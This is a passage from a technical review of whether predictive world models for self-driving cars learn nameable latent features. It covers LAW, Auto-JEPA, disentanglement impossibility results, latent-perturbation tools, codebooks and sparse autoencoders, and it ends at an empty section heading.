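In a virtual town with about 6 km of road and 100 other vehicles, the model earned much higher rewards than four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which barely learned to drive. A version trained without masks also beat all four, so the model did not need the masks to learn. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the four algorithms lacked the decoders as well as the predictive latent state, though they had the same image encoder and a memory of earlier frames. Reconstructing the images might account for much of the gain.

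Chen and colleagues measured readability by comparing decoded masks with the correct ones in 10,000 simulated frames. The mean difference was 0.032 per pixel and colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which they regard as highly accurate. But an average over the whole picture can stay low even when a mask misses a small object. Leaving out a car that covers 40 of the mask's 4,096 pixels raises that frame's error by less than 0.01.

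Two crashes show how an engineer might use the masks. In one, at an intersection, the mask omitted the vehicle that the car hit, perhaps because the sensor images were too coarse to show it clearly. In the other, a vehicle was standing partly in the car's lane, but the mask showed it entirely within its own lane. The researchers suspect that the model had rarely encountered a vehicle straddling two lanes. Both explanations are plausible, but the policy takes the latent state as input, not the mask, so the mask, like other decoded scenes, may differ from what the policy used. Chen and colleagues concede that their method gives no insight into how the model makes its decisions.

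The mask is readable because the researchers trained a decoder on labelled masks, as with the auxiliary heads in UniAD. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving Perception with Sequential Latent Representation Learning* (Chen, Xu and Tomizuka, 2020) extended the approach to separate outputs for the positions of other vehicles, the local road map and the car's own position, each trained on labelled targets. That system perceives but does not drive. One could test what prediction contributes by itself by freezing the version trained without masks and fitting a mask decoder to its latent state. Chen and colleagues used that version only to compare driving performance.

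### Sixteen units for cars and sixteen for lanes

In *On the Road With 16 Neurons*, Plebe and Da Lio (2020) chose which concepts parts of the latent space would represent before training the model. They assigned one block of 16 units to cars and another 16 to lanes, and trained both blocks to also help predict how the road scene would change. They tested the model on SYNTHIA, a dataset of computer-generated street scenes. According to *Cognitive-inspired Perceptual Model* (2020), a short paper on the same design, this division lets researchers manipulate each concept individually.

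Of the approaches in this section, this one comes closest to producing features that can be named, but the names come from the designers, not from the prediction task. The names are also too coarse to show which number encodes what. The sixteen numbers labelled "cars" together have to encode how many cars there are, where they are and how they are moving. Every further concept needs its own block and training target, so an engineer who wanted a feature for "no room to pass" would have to think of it before training and find a way to label it. The work also covers only visual prediction, not planning, so it does not show whether a planner connected to the two blocks would use the car block only for cars.

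### Predicting latent vectors instead of images

A model that has to reconstruct camera images uses much of its capacity on building fronts, clouds and shadows. Predicting the latent vectors that the network itself will compute from the next frame takes less capacity. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method that does this, called LAW, in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model*. It works with or without labelled perception tasks.

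An encoder first turns the current camera images into a set of $L$ latent vectors, $v_t^1,\dots,v_t^L$. In the version without perception labels, there is one vector per camera view. A decoder uses these vectors to plan a path, given as a list of waypoints. LAW then strings the waypoint coordinates together into one long vector, attaches a copy to every latent vector, and passes each combination through a small network that restores the original size. The results contain both the scene and the intended action. A transformer takes all of them together and outputs a prediction $\hat v_{t+1}^i$ for each latent vector of the next frame, half a second later on nuScenes. Finally, the same encoder processes the real next frame, and the training loss is the squared difference:

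$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lVert \hat v_{t+1}^{\,i}-v_{t+1}^{\,i}\big\rVert^2$$

The paper calls the prediction loss a mean squared error, although its printed formula lacks the square. The full loss adds the distance between the planned waypoints and the human driver's path. The version with perception tasks also adds losses for predicting the motion of other vehicles and drawing the map. The model plans its path from the current latent vectors alone, so the predicted vectors affect driving only through training.

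On nuScenes, without perception labels, the prediction task reduced both path error and collisions, and it helped more when the transformer received the planned waypoints:

| Input to the prediction | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction task | 0.71 m | 0.41% |
| Current latent vectors | 0.68 m | 0.37% |
| Current latent vectors and planned waypoints | 0.61 m | 0.30% |

Li and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that accurate prediction depends on the car's action, but there is another possible explanation. The next frame comes from a recording, so it shows the result of what the human driver did. When the planned waypoints feed into the prediction, moving them closer to the human path can also reduce the latent loss. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a second training signal for the path and not from richer latent vectors. The experiment measured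 only driving performance, so it cannot separate the two effects.

Path error also depended on how far ahead the model predicted. It was lowest, at 0.58 m, when the model predicted 1.5 seconds ahead. At ten seconds it was 0.72 m, no better than with no prediction task. Li and colleagues suggest that too little changes in half a second, while a scene three seconds later may already be too different to predict well.

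The NAVSIM result is more convincing, because nuScenes is mostly straight driving. NAVSIM's first version uses an earlier score, PDMS, which multiplies a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort by the collision and drivable-area checks. The prediction task raised PDMS from 77.5 to 84.6 out of 100, and the share of plans that stayed on the drivable surface rose from 89.4% to 95.4%. In closed-loop driving in CARLA, the driving score rose from 67.9 to 70.1, but each figure has a spread of more than two points, so the gain might be noise.

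### Why a constant encoder would score perfectly

The encoder produces both the starting point of the prediction and its target, so training can lower the latent loss by making the target easier to predict. If the encoder outputs the same vector $c$ for every image, the target is always $c$, and a predictor that always outputs $c$ has a loss of exactly zero. The latent vectors then contain no information about the van, the road or anything else in the images, a failure researchers call collapse.

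A constant latent state would also reduce both divergence terms in Chen and colleagues' bound to zero, but the reconstruction terms would be very poor because no decoder can redraw a changing scene from a constant. In LAW, the waypoint loss similarly discourages a constant latent vector, which would produce the same path in every scene.

The waypoint loss rules out complete collapse but gives weaker protection against milder forms. For example, a latent vector might have two entries. One encodes the distance to a parked van, which the model can predict almost perfectly. The other encodes whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out in the next second, which the model cannot predict at all. The best prediction for the second entry is its average, so if the entry has a variance of 1, the expected squared error is also 1. If the encoder multiplies that entry by 0.1, the error falls to 0.01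 although the prediction is no better. The planner can still recover the information by multiplying the entry by ten, so the driving might not change. But the information about the pedestrian now produces only a tiny variation in the latent vector, and a researcher searching for the strongest features could easily miss it.

This example also shows a weakness in the original hypothesis. A prediction loss favours what is predictable, which is not always what matters for driving. It favours buildings beside the road, which are mostly irrelevant, over a pedestrian's next step, which is hard to predict but may be the most important thing in the scene. The planning loss has to keep such hard-to-predict information in the latent vector, and it can do so only if the human drivers in the recordings reacted to it.

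Designers can make collapse less likely in several ways. They can compute the target with a frozen network, which training can't simplify. They can stop the gradient at the target, so the loss changes the prediction but does not directly push the encoder towards easier targets. They can also use a contrastive loss, which requires each prediction to be closer to its own target than to the targets of other scenes. This is impossible if all predictions are the same. *HanoiWorld* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) mentions another remedy, variance regularisation, which penalises latent entries that barely vary between scenes.

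### Three uses for the prediction in planners of 2026

LAW uses the prediction only as a training task. *DriveFuture*, a paper from May 2026, argues that this mixes current and future information in the latent space, and instead makes the predicted future an input to the planner. A transformer predicts the latent vectors of a later moment from the current scene's latent vectors and a candidate path. The planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path over many steps. At each step it uses first the current scene and then the predicted future.

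During training, the model may look at the real future frame. An attention layer uses that frame to correct the prediction, and training gradually phases the correction out:

$$\tilde Z = \alpha\, Z^{\text{corrected}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat Z$$

Here $\hat Z$ is the uncorrected prediction, and $\alpha$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 during training, so the planner ends up working with the kind of input it will have on the road. The gradient stops at the real future frame. A separate loss for drawing a labelled bird's-eye map keeps the encoder from retaining only what helps to copy the human driver's path.

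Once the car is driving, *DriveFuture* needs a path to predict the future and the predicted future to choose a path. Its planner therefore starts with a rough path extrapolated from the car's speed and acceleration, then gradually switches to its own half-finished plan.

On navhard, the two-stage NAVSIM test, the model scored 30.9 on EPDMS without future frames in training. It scored 32.1 when it used them as a regression target, much as LAW does, and 34.6 when the predicted future was an input to the planner. All three versions used the same guidance from candidate paths. Without that guidance, the version with the future as an input scored 32.0. The gain also depends on the settings. The score was 28.2 with four predicted vectors instead of 16, 29.2 when the correction was phased out earlier, and 28.9 when it was phased out later, all below the 30.9 scored without future frames. The published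 result of 55.5 includes a trajectory scorer from GTRS, which the researchers left out of these comparisons.

In *Auto-JEPA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict a latent description of the car's own path over the next four seconds, a much narrower target than the scene. They first train a network to turn each recorded path of eight waypoints into eight vectors of 1,024 numbers and to reconstruct the path from them. They then freeze the encoding half. A second network learns to predict the eight vectors from four front-camera frames, the car's last four positions and the route instruction. The frozen target and a contrastive loss guard against collapse.

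The planner uses the prediction as a search key. It compares the predicted vectors with the stored vectors of 110,335 recorded paths and retrieves the 300 most similar. A scorer ranks these candidates for the current scene, and a filter rejects those likely to leave the drivable area. The complete system reached a PDMS of 91.3. When Yang and colleagues replaced the predicted key with one fixed vector for every scene, the score fell to 52.6. Without the scorer, taking the most similar path that passed the filter gave 87.6.

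The fall to 52.6 is strong evidence that the planner depends on the predicted vectors, but we learn little from it about what they encode. A fixed key retrieves the same 300 paths at any speed, so a key that encoded only the car's speed and the route would do better. In LAW's comparison on the same benchmark, a small network given only the ego status scored 65.6.

Yang and colleagues also tested what the prediction responds to. In 15,364 scenes, they covered all vehicles and other moving road users in the camera frames, then compared this with covering random areas of the same size. Covering the road users changed the predicted vectors by an average of 0.080 (one minus the cosine similarity), compared with 0.027 for the random areas. The change was larger for road users in 71.1% of scenes. In a few example scenes, the plan shifted when they covered a vehicle that affected the car's path,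 but barely changed when they covered one that did not. This shows that the predicted vectors depend on other road users, even though training used no labels for them. The test is fairly easy to pass, since random patches can land on sky or empty pavement. Like Kim and Canny's test with blacked-out regions, it identifies which parts of the image matter, not what any feature represents.

These vectors should match driving behaviour closely, because they are trained to predict a description of the car's path. They may not capture the reasons for that behaviour. If the car will come to rest in the same way behind a stopped van and at a red light, the target is the same in both cases, so even a perfect prediction could show that the car is about to stop without showing why.

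*RAF-VLA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses future frames to shape the hidden states of a vision-language-action model, which starts as a general model trained on images and text and learns to output a driving path. The researchers add eight vectors to the model's input, four for the scene one second ahead and four for the scene four seconds ahead. During training, a small projection network must turn the processed versions of these vectors into the features that a frozen encoder computes from the real future frames. Afterwards, the researchers discard the encoder and projection network but keep the added vectors, which the part of the model that plans the path can use.

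This alignment raised PDMS from 87.92 to 89.13. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the model with alignment scored 90.03, against 88.85 without it. Alignment lengthened training by 3.8% and added about a millisecond to the time taken to produce each plan. But the baseline lacked the eight extra vectors, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of future frames from the benefit of extra computation. A fairer baseline would keep the vectors and train them without a future target. Aligning with frames at one, two, three and four seconds together gave 88.62, slightly less than the 88.93 for the one-second frame alone.

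### Better driving without a test of meaning

The driving results mostly support the first claim. LAW, *DriveFuture* and RAF-VLA each scored higher on NAVSIM when trained with future frames, although the gains ranged from about one to seven points and may have more than one cause. These three papers offer almost no evidence for the other two claims, because their main experiments measure driving quality and, for RAF-VLA, computing time. LAW's paper includes a single scene in which its maps and vehicle forecasts capture details that VAD misses just before a rear-end collision, but those outputs come from decoders trained on labels. Chen and colleagues tested readability with a labelled decoder, and Yang and colleagues tested sensitivity to parts of the image. None of the five planners' papers tested whether an individual latent feature has a meaning a person could name.

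Testing readability would take little extra work, because the comparisons in LAW and RAF-VLA already required training the same planner with and without the prediction loss. Researchers could freeze both versions and fit identical probes for the distance to the vehicle ahead, its speed and the width of the free space beside it. If the hypothesis is right, the probes should score higher on the version trained with the prediction loss, especially for quantities that change over time. Kim and colleagues could also have used their projection network as a ready-made probe before discarding it, by measuring how well it recovers the future features in new scenes.

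Higher probe scores would not settle whether the latent vectors contain nameable features. RAF-VLA's projection network is nonlinear, so the hidden states can satisfy the alignment loss without storing the future in any simple form. LAW's loss doesn't favour any direction in the latent space, because rotating every latent vector in the same way and adjusting the surrounding layers to match would leave the squared error unchanged. Researchers who want nameable features from a driving world model therefore have to look for them after training, with separate tools such as sparse autoencoders.

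## Why a predictive latent vector need not have nameable parts

The rotation that leaves LAW's prediction loss unchanged can scramble what the individual numbers in a latent vector mean.

### A rotated vector predicts just as well

Suppose a latent vector $z$ has two entries, the car's speed and the gap to a stopped van. At 10 m/s and 20 m, $z = (10, 20)$. If the car holds its speed for half a second, the gap shrinks by 5 m, and a matrix $A$ can make this prediction:

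$$\hat z_{t+1} = A z_t,\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A\begin{pmatrix}10\\20\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10\\15\end{pmatrix}$$

A second model could use the latent vector $Rz$ instead, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. Its transpose $R^\top$ reverses the rotation, so $R^\top R$ is the identity. The second model predicts with the matrix $RAR^\top$, which reverses the rotation, applies $A$ and rotates again. Because rotation preserves lengths, the squared error is the same:

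$$\lVert Rz_{t+1}-RAR^\top Rz_t\rVert^2=\lVert R(z_{t+1}-Az_t)\rVert^2=\lVert z_{t+1}-Az_t\rVert^2$$

For a rotation of 45 degrees, the numbers are

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Rz_t\approx\begin{pmatrix}21.2\\7.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad RAR^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\-0.25&1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The second model predicts about (17.7, 3.5), which is (10, 15) rotated. If the van starts to roll and the real gap is 16 m, the first model is off by 1 in one entry and the second is off by 0.71 in both entries. The total squared error is 1 in each case.

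Neither 21.2 nor 7.1 is a quantity a driver would name. The first is the sum of speed and gap, divided by $\sqrt2$, so it is also 21.2 for a car travelling at 20 m/s and 10 m from the van, which is far more dangerous.

Rotating the planner's weights along with the latent vector leaves its output unchanged. A linear probe can still recover the speed exactly, by subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by $\sqrt2$. So a direction that represents speed still exists, but a researcher cannot use the prediction loss to distinguish it from any other direction. The argument also covers nonlinear predictors, since the second model can reverse the rotation, apply the first model's predictor and rotate the result. Real networks are not perfectly symmetrical, because some of their operations act on single entries, but this is no reason to expect their axes to line up with speed and gap.

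Under favourable conditions, rotation is the only ambiguity left. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, assume that the true state $z$ has a normal distribution, that the images fully determine it, and that it changes linearly with the action $a$, so that $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\text{noise}$. They also require the encoder's output to have a standard normal distribution, which prevents collapse. They prove that every model with the lowest possible loss then outputs $Qz$, where $Q$ is some rotation or reflection, and predicts with

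$$F(y,a)=QAQ^\top y+QBa$$

Every choice of $Q$ reaches the same minimum.

The proof also assumes that every part of the state is fairly predictable. If the previous state and action predict 90% of the variance in the most predictable part, they must predict more than 81% (the square of 0.9) of the variance in the least predictable part. A pedestrian's next step might well be less predictable than that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the researchers' simulations recovery got worse gradually, with no sudden failure at the boundary.

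Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, reach a similar result for a method that pulls the latent vectors of related views together while keeping their overall distribution normal. They tested it on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a normal distribution, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95% of the variance in the learned vectors. On recordings of the arm moving towards goals, it never explained more than 50%. Cars in traffic also move towards goals, so driving recordings probably resemble the second case more.

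### The impossibility theorem for unlabelled images

Researchers call a latent vector disentangled if each entry follows one factor of the scene, such as the gap, and does not respond to the others. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled images alone. Their theorem assumes at least two factors that vary independently, so that their joint density is a product:

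$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i),\qquad d>1$$

There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Changing any one factor changes every entry of $f(z)$. A model with the scrambled latents $f(z)$ can generate the same images with the same probabilities as a model with the original latents, so we cannot use the images to choose between them. The result also holds for distributions that change when rotated, such as a uniform distribution over a square.

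The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating images, but real scenes may have structure that a method can exploit if it makes the right assumptions. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to driving world models, which receive frames in order and often the car's actions too.

In practice, though, Locatello and colleagues had little success producing disentangled latents without labels. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods designed for this purpose. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

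### What could fix the axes

Most of those six methods penalise statistical dependence between latent entries. This suits driving poorly because speed and following distance are correlated: drivers usually leave longer gaps at higher speeds. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues prove that if the true factors are correlated but the model treats its latents as independent, the model can match the data perfectly only with entangled latents. If its latents were disentangled, it would generate combinations that hardly ever occur, such as fast cars almost touching.

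They confirmed the problem by training thousands of models on simple images. In one set, they made object size and viewing angle strongly correlated. The average entanglement score for this pair was 0.38, compared with 0.08 when the two factors were independent. Typically, one latent tracked size and angle increasing together, and another tracked one increasing as the other decreased. The 45-degree rotation of speed and gap mixes those two factors in a similar way.

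When the missing factor is known, a surprisingly small number of labels can help. With 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear correction that reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 1,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Driving logs already record speed, and annotated datasets include the gap. But labels can only fix axes for concepts that someone has defined, so an engineer would have to decide what counts as "no room to pass" before labelling any scenes.

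Another group of results uses an auxiliary variable, extra information recorded with each image. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, suggest using the time index or the history of the recording as this variable, and train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from shuffled ones. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) extends the idea to models that generate images. If the auxiliary variable changes the distribution of the factors in enough different ways, training can recover each factor, up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one.

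For driving, the auxiliary variable might be the type of road. But these results generally require the factors to be independent once the auxiliary variable is known, and speed and gap are still related on a single motorway. The guarantees also assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the original results do not show how much data is enough in practice.

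Changes over time can also help identify the factors if they tend to change one at a time. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured more than 300,000 movements of object outlines in YouTube and driving videos. Most changes between frames were small, with occasional large jumps. The researchers proved that if each factor changes independently in this way, a model that correctly matches the distribution of successive image pairs recovers the factors up to their order and sign.

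The training method penalises the sum of absolute changes, which, unlike the sum of squared changes, depends on how the axes are rotated. When the car approaches the van at constant speed, the gap changes by 5 and the speed by 0, a total of 5. On the rotated axes, both numbers change by 3.5, a total of 7.1, so the penalty is lower on the original axes. If the car brakes and within half a second its speed falls by 2 m/s and the gap by 4.5 m, the total is 6.5 on the original axes but 6.4 on the rotated ones. The penalty can therefore be lower on the rotated axes when several quantities change together, as they do in braking.

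On pedestrian outlines taken from driving videos, the method's latents had an average correlation of 80% with the pedestrians' position and size, compared with 68% and 59% for two other methods. This is encouraging, but isolated outlines are much simpler than camera images. The researchers acknowledge that real factors depend on each other, and that when one object hides another, the image may not contain enough information to recover both.

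### What recorded actions can add

Actions can also help a model separate latent factors. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) observes that an action usually affects only a few things, and proves conditions under which favouring such sparse effects separates the factors. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the approach to cases where it can separate them only partly. Braking has sparse effects if the model describes the scene in map coordinates, where it changes only the car's own motion, but not if the model describes objects by their distance from the car, since braking then affects every object in view.

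To learn the effect of an action, a model also needs recordings in which drivers act differently in the same situation. If every driver braked identically at a given speed and gap, a model could attribute the slower approach to the scene instead of the brakes and still predict every recording correctly. Zhang and colleagues quantified this problem. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the part of the action that the state does not determine, on a scale where actions as a whole have a standard deviation of 1. When the car acts differently from the recorded drivers, a model's excess squared error can grow by a factor of $1/\sigma^2$ from its value on recorded driving, which is a factor of 100 when $\sigma = 0.1$.

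Driving data may well have this problem. Zhai and colleagues trained a network on nuScenes without camera input, and its success suggests that drivers in that dataset rarely did anything unexpected, though this evidence is indirect and comes from a single dataset. Developers can't safely make a test car brake at random in traffic, but they could generate more varied actions in a simulator.

*CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the more modest goal of separating everything that causes the action from everything that does not. A model trained only to imitate may use more latents than the demonstrator's actions depend on. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, limiting the number of connections between latents and actions removes the surplus. The method allows the two groups of latents to be correlated and needs no deliberate experiments. They tested it on simulated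 data and robots, not on cars.

In the van scene, this would separate speed and gap from the van's colour and the buildings behind it. But the theorem recovers the relevant latents only as a block, up to an invertible transformation within it, so speed and gap could still appear as 21.2 and 7.1.

### Moving one latent at a time in a steering network

In *Exploring Latent Pathways*, Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) tried to name the latents of a driving model by changing them one at a time. Their model uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into 32 latents and reconstructs the image from them. The encoder estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each latent, and a penalty pulls these towards a standard normal distribution. A neural circuit policy, a sparsely connected recurrent network of 19 neurons, then converts the latents into a steering command.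 The researchers trained both parts together on five hours of driving to reconstruct the current image and match the driver's steering, but not to predict future frames.

The automatic latent perturbation tool raises and lowers one latent by two standard deviations, redraws the image at each value, and subtracts one image from the other. It keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest values in the difference image and uses a separate segmentation model, trained on labelled images, to identify what they show. For example, some latents mainly changed road edges, and others mainly changed the outlines of vehicles. The names given to the latents therefore come from the segmentation model's labels, although the latents were learned without labels.

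The tool also sends the altered latents to the steering network. If $\hat y^{+}$, $\hat y^{-}$ and $\hat y^{0}$ are the steering commands for the raised, lowered and original latent, the impact score is

$$I=\frac{|\hat y^{+}-\hat y^{0}|+|\hat y^{-}-\hat y^{0}|+|\hat y^{+}-\hat y^{-}|}{3}$$

In the 10% of cases where the model steered least accurately, the scores ranged from about 0.1 to 2.5, and latent 2 varied particularly widely. In the most accurate 10%, the scores stayed between 0 and 0.5. Bairouk and colleagues suggest that the high scores may indicate critical features such as unexpected obstacles.

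Another possible explanation is the size of the change. An autoencoder of this kind usually gives a small standard deviation to a latent that encodes something precisely, and one close to 1 to a latent it hardly uses. The tool may therefore change the most informative latents least. If the encoder also gives larger standard deviations for difficult images, the tool makes larger changes on those images, and the scores rise even if the steering network is no more sensitive.

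The experiment shows that changing a single latent changes the steering, but it gives much weaker support for the latents' names, because the score does not depend on whether the car steers left or right. A latent named "vehicle" could score highly even if it steered the car towards another vehicle. Locatello and colleagues' results also suggest that retraining the model with a different random seed could spread the same information differently across the latents.

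The autoencoder may have made steering less accurate. The average test error was 4.67 with the autoencoder and 3.22 when the same steering network used a conventional image network. However, the errors varied so much between the ten parts of the dataset used for testing that the size of any loss of accuracy is uncertain.

### Discrete codes for pieces of a path

A codebook, which is a learned list of vectors, avoids the rotation problem. The model replaces each latent vector with the nearest one on the list. Rotating the latent vectors and the codebook together leaves the distances unchanged, so every latent vector keeps the same code number. A researcher could collect all the moments that share a code number and look for what they have in common.

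Yao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds*, use codebooks to train LaPla, a planner built on a vision-language model. They first train an autoencoder on recorded paths. At each time step, it turns the car's displacement and heading, together with its recent motion, into a latent vector $r^{(0)}$. Four codebooks then describe this vector in turn. The first supplies the nearest code vector, and each later one describes whatever remains:

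$$r^{(l)}=r^{(l-1)}-e^{(l)},\qquad l=1,\dots,4$$

Here $e^{(l)}$ is the vector in codebook $l$ closest to $r^{(l-1)}$. The sum of the four chosen vectors approximates the original vector. With 64, 64, 128 and 128 entries, the codebooks store 384 vectors but allow about 67 million combinations.

The table gives the average position error, in centimetres, after encoding a path and reconstructing it. K-Disk is an existing method that uses a single list of typical movements.

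| Vectors stored | K-Disk | One codebook | Four codebooks, no recent motion | Four codebooks with recent motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 24.0 | 31.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 192 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 384 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Four codebooks are far more accurate than one, partly because they give a longer description. One choice from 384 vectors provides less than 9 bits of information, while four choices from the largest set of codebooks provide 26. The longer description is also harder to name, since nobody can inspect all 67 million combinations. A researcher could try to name the entries of the first codebook alone, but these describe the movement only roughly.

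Even a code with a clear name would describe only the shape of a path, not a whole manoeuvre. The autoencoder receives no information about the scene, so its codes, like Auto-JEPA's path descriptions, do not show why the car is stopping. Each code also covers a single time step, whereas overtaking takes several seconds. Yao and colleagues plausibly describe the first codebooks as capturing broad movements, such as turning or going straight, and the later ones as adding detail, but they did not test whether particular codes match particular manoeuvres. They measured reconstruction accuracy and how many codes were in use.

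LaPla also doesn't choose among the codes when it plans. It uses them to represent the car's past motion, but plans with continuous latent vectors, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into a path. This avoids the rounding errors of a codebook. In closed-loop simulation, LaPla completed 37 of 60 scenarios without leaving the road or causing a collision, compared with 17 for AutoVLA, a planner that does output discrete codes. LaPla also caused seven collisions to AutoVLA's three, which the researchers attribute to more proactive driving. An engineer could look up the codes nearest to LaPla's plan afterwards, but they would only approximate the plan and wouldn't show how the model chose it.

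### What prediction can promise about names

Under the conditions that Zhang and colleagues set out, a latent vector trained on prediction contains the whole state in a form that a linear probe can read, so a modest number of labels should be enough to find the direction for speed or gap. Real driving data probably meet those conditions only in part. Even if they met them all, prediction alone would not determine which directions to name or ensure that two separately trained models had the same axes. Sparse autoencoders also assume that only a few features are active in any one scene, so how meaningful their features are depends on how accurate that assumption is for driving.

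## Splitting a latent vector into named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a latent vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. The list usually has more entries than the vector, because networks appear to represent more features than the vector has dimensions. Suppose an SAE used the same two directions whenever the car came up behind a stopped van, and they turned out to mean "vehicle ahead" and "gap closing". An engineer could then read the SAE's output much like the log of a modular pipeline.

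### More features than dimensions

Researchers call this superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. The researchers expected some of their findings to carry over to real models, but were much less sure that the exact geometry would.

A latent vector of two numbers is enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose a network uses it for three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

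$$d_{\text{vehicle}}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad d_{\text{red light}}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.87\end{pmatrix},\qquad d_{\text{pedestrian}}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

When the feature for a van ahead has a strength of 2, the latent vector is (2, 0). At the same strength, a red light gives (−1, 1.73) and a pedestrian gives (−1, −1.73). The first number, or neuron, changes in all three cases, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

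Superposition probably explains only some polysemantic neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition and polysemanticity as related but distinct. The rotated vector of speed and gap shows the difference, because each of its numbers mixes both quantities even though the vector has room to store them separately. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that in robot control models, a single quantity such as the gripper's action also spreads over several numbers.

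Features that share space can interfere with each other. The van's vector (2, 0), for example, has a strength of −1 along the red-light direction, although there is no light in the scene. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. Two independent features that each occur in 1% of scenes coincide in only one scene in 10,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. This reasoning is harder to apply to driving, because a child running into the road is both rare and safety-critical, and vans, red lights and pedestrians are not independent, since they tend to appear together at junctions.

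### Encoder, selection and decoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed a widely used version of the method for OpenAI's language models. For a latent vector $h$, it computes

$$s=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_i s_i d_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature and gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the code also zeroes any negative score that remains. The decoder multiplies each remaining score, or strength, $s_i$ by that feature's direction $d_i$, then sums the results and adds a learned offset $b$. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}$ and uses no labels. Older versions had no fixed $k$ and instead penalised the sum of the strengths, which also shrank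 every strength towards zero.

In the two-number example, let $b=0$, $k=2$, and the encoder's rows equal the three directions. For the van alone, $h=(2,0)$ and the scores are 2, −1 and −1. Only the vehicle feature stays active, and the reconstruction is exact.

Adding a red light with a strength of 1 changes the latent vector to (1.5, 0.87), and the scores become 1.5 for the vehicle, 0 for the red light and −1.5 for the pedestrian. The SAE's output then has a slightly weaker vehicle and no red light, yet its reconstruction, (1.5, 0), still keeps 75% of the vector's squared length. A trained encoder can do better because its rows don't have to equal the feature directions, but a single round of scoring can still miss features that interfere with each other.

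Large SAEs also tend to waste much of their list. Many features stop activating at some point in training, and because a feature with zero strength has no effect on the loss, nothing pulls it back. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die in this way. They first set the encoder's initial rows equal to the decoder's directions. They then added a loss that makes dead features reconstruct whatever the active ones missed:

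$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert (h-\hat h)-\hat e_{\text{dead}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat e_{\text{dead}}$ is a reconstruction that uses only the highest-scoring dead features, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the extra term. With both remedies, only 7% of the features in a 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

A low reconstruction loss does not guarantee that the features are informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely long list with $k=1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible vector, and nobody would learn anything from it. They also tested how well GPT-4 performs when it has to continue from the reconstruction. With the largest SAE, it kept 98.2% of its performance by a common measure, but was only about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

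The gap can be larger in models that act. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained SAEs on OpenVLA, a robot control model that completed 68% of its simulated tasks. At one middle layer, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variance, but the robot completed none of its tasks when the model ran on the SAE's reconstruction. The robot typically stalled. OpenVLA picks each action from a set of discrete steps, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one. A second model, which outputs continuous actions, kept a success rate of at least 95% at every layer tested. A planner that chooses among fixed trajectories might be similarly fragile, since a small change in the scores can change which trajectory it picks.

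### How a feature gets its name

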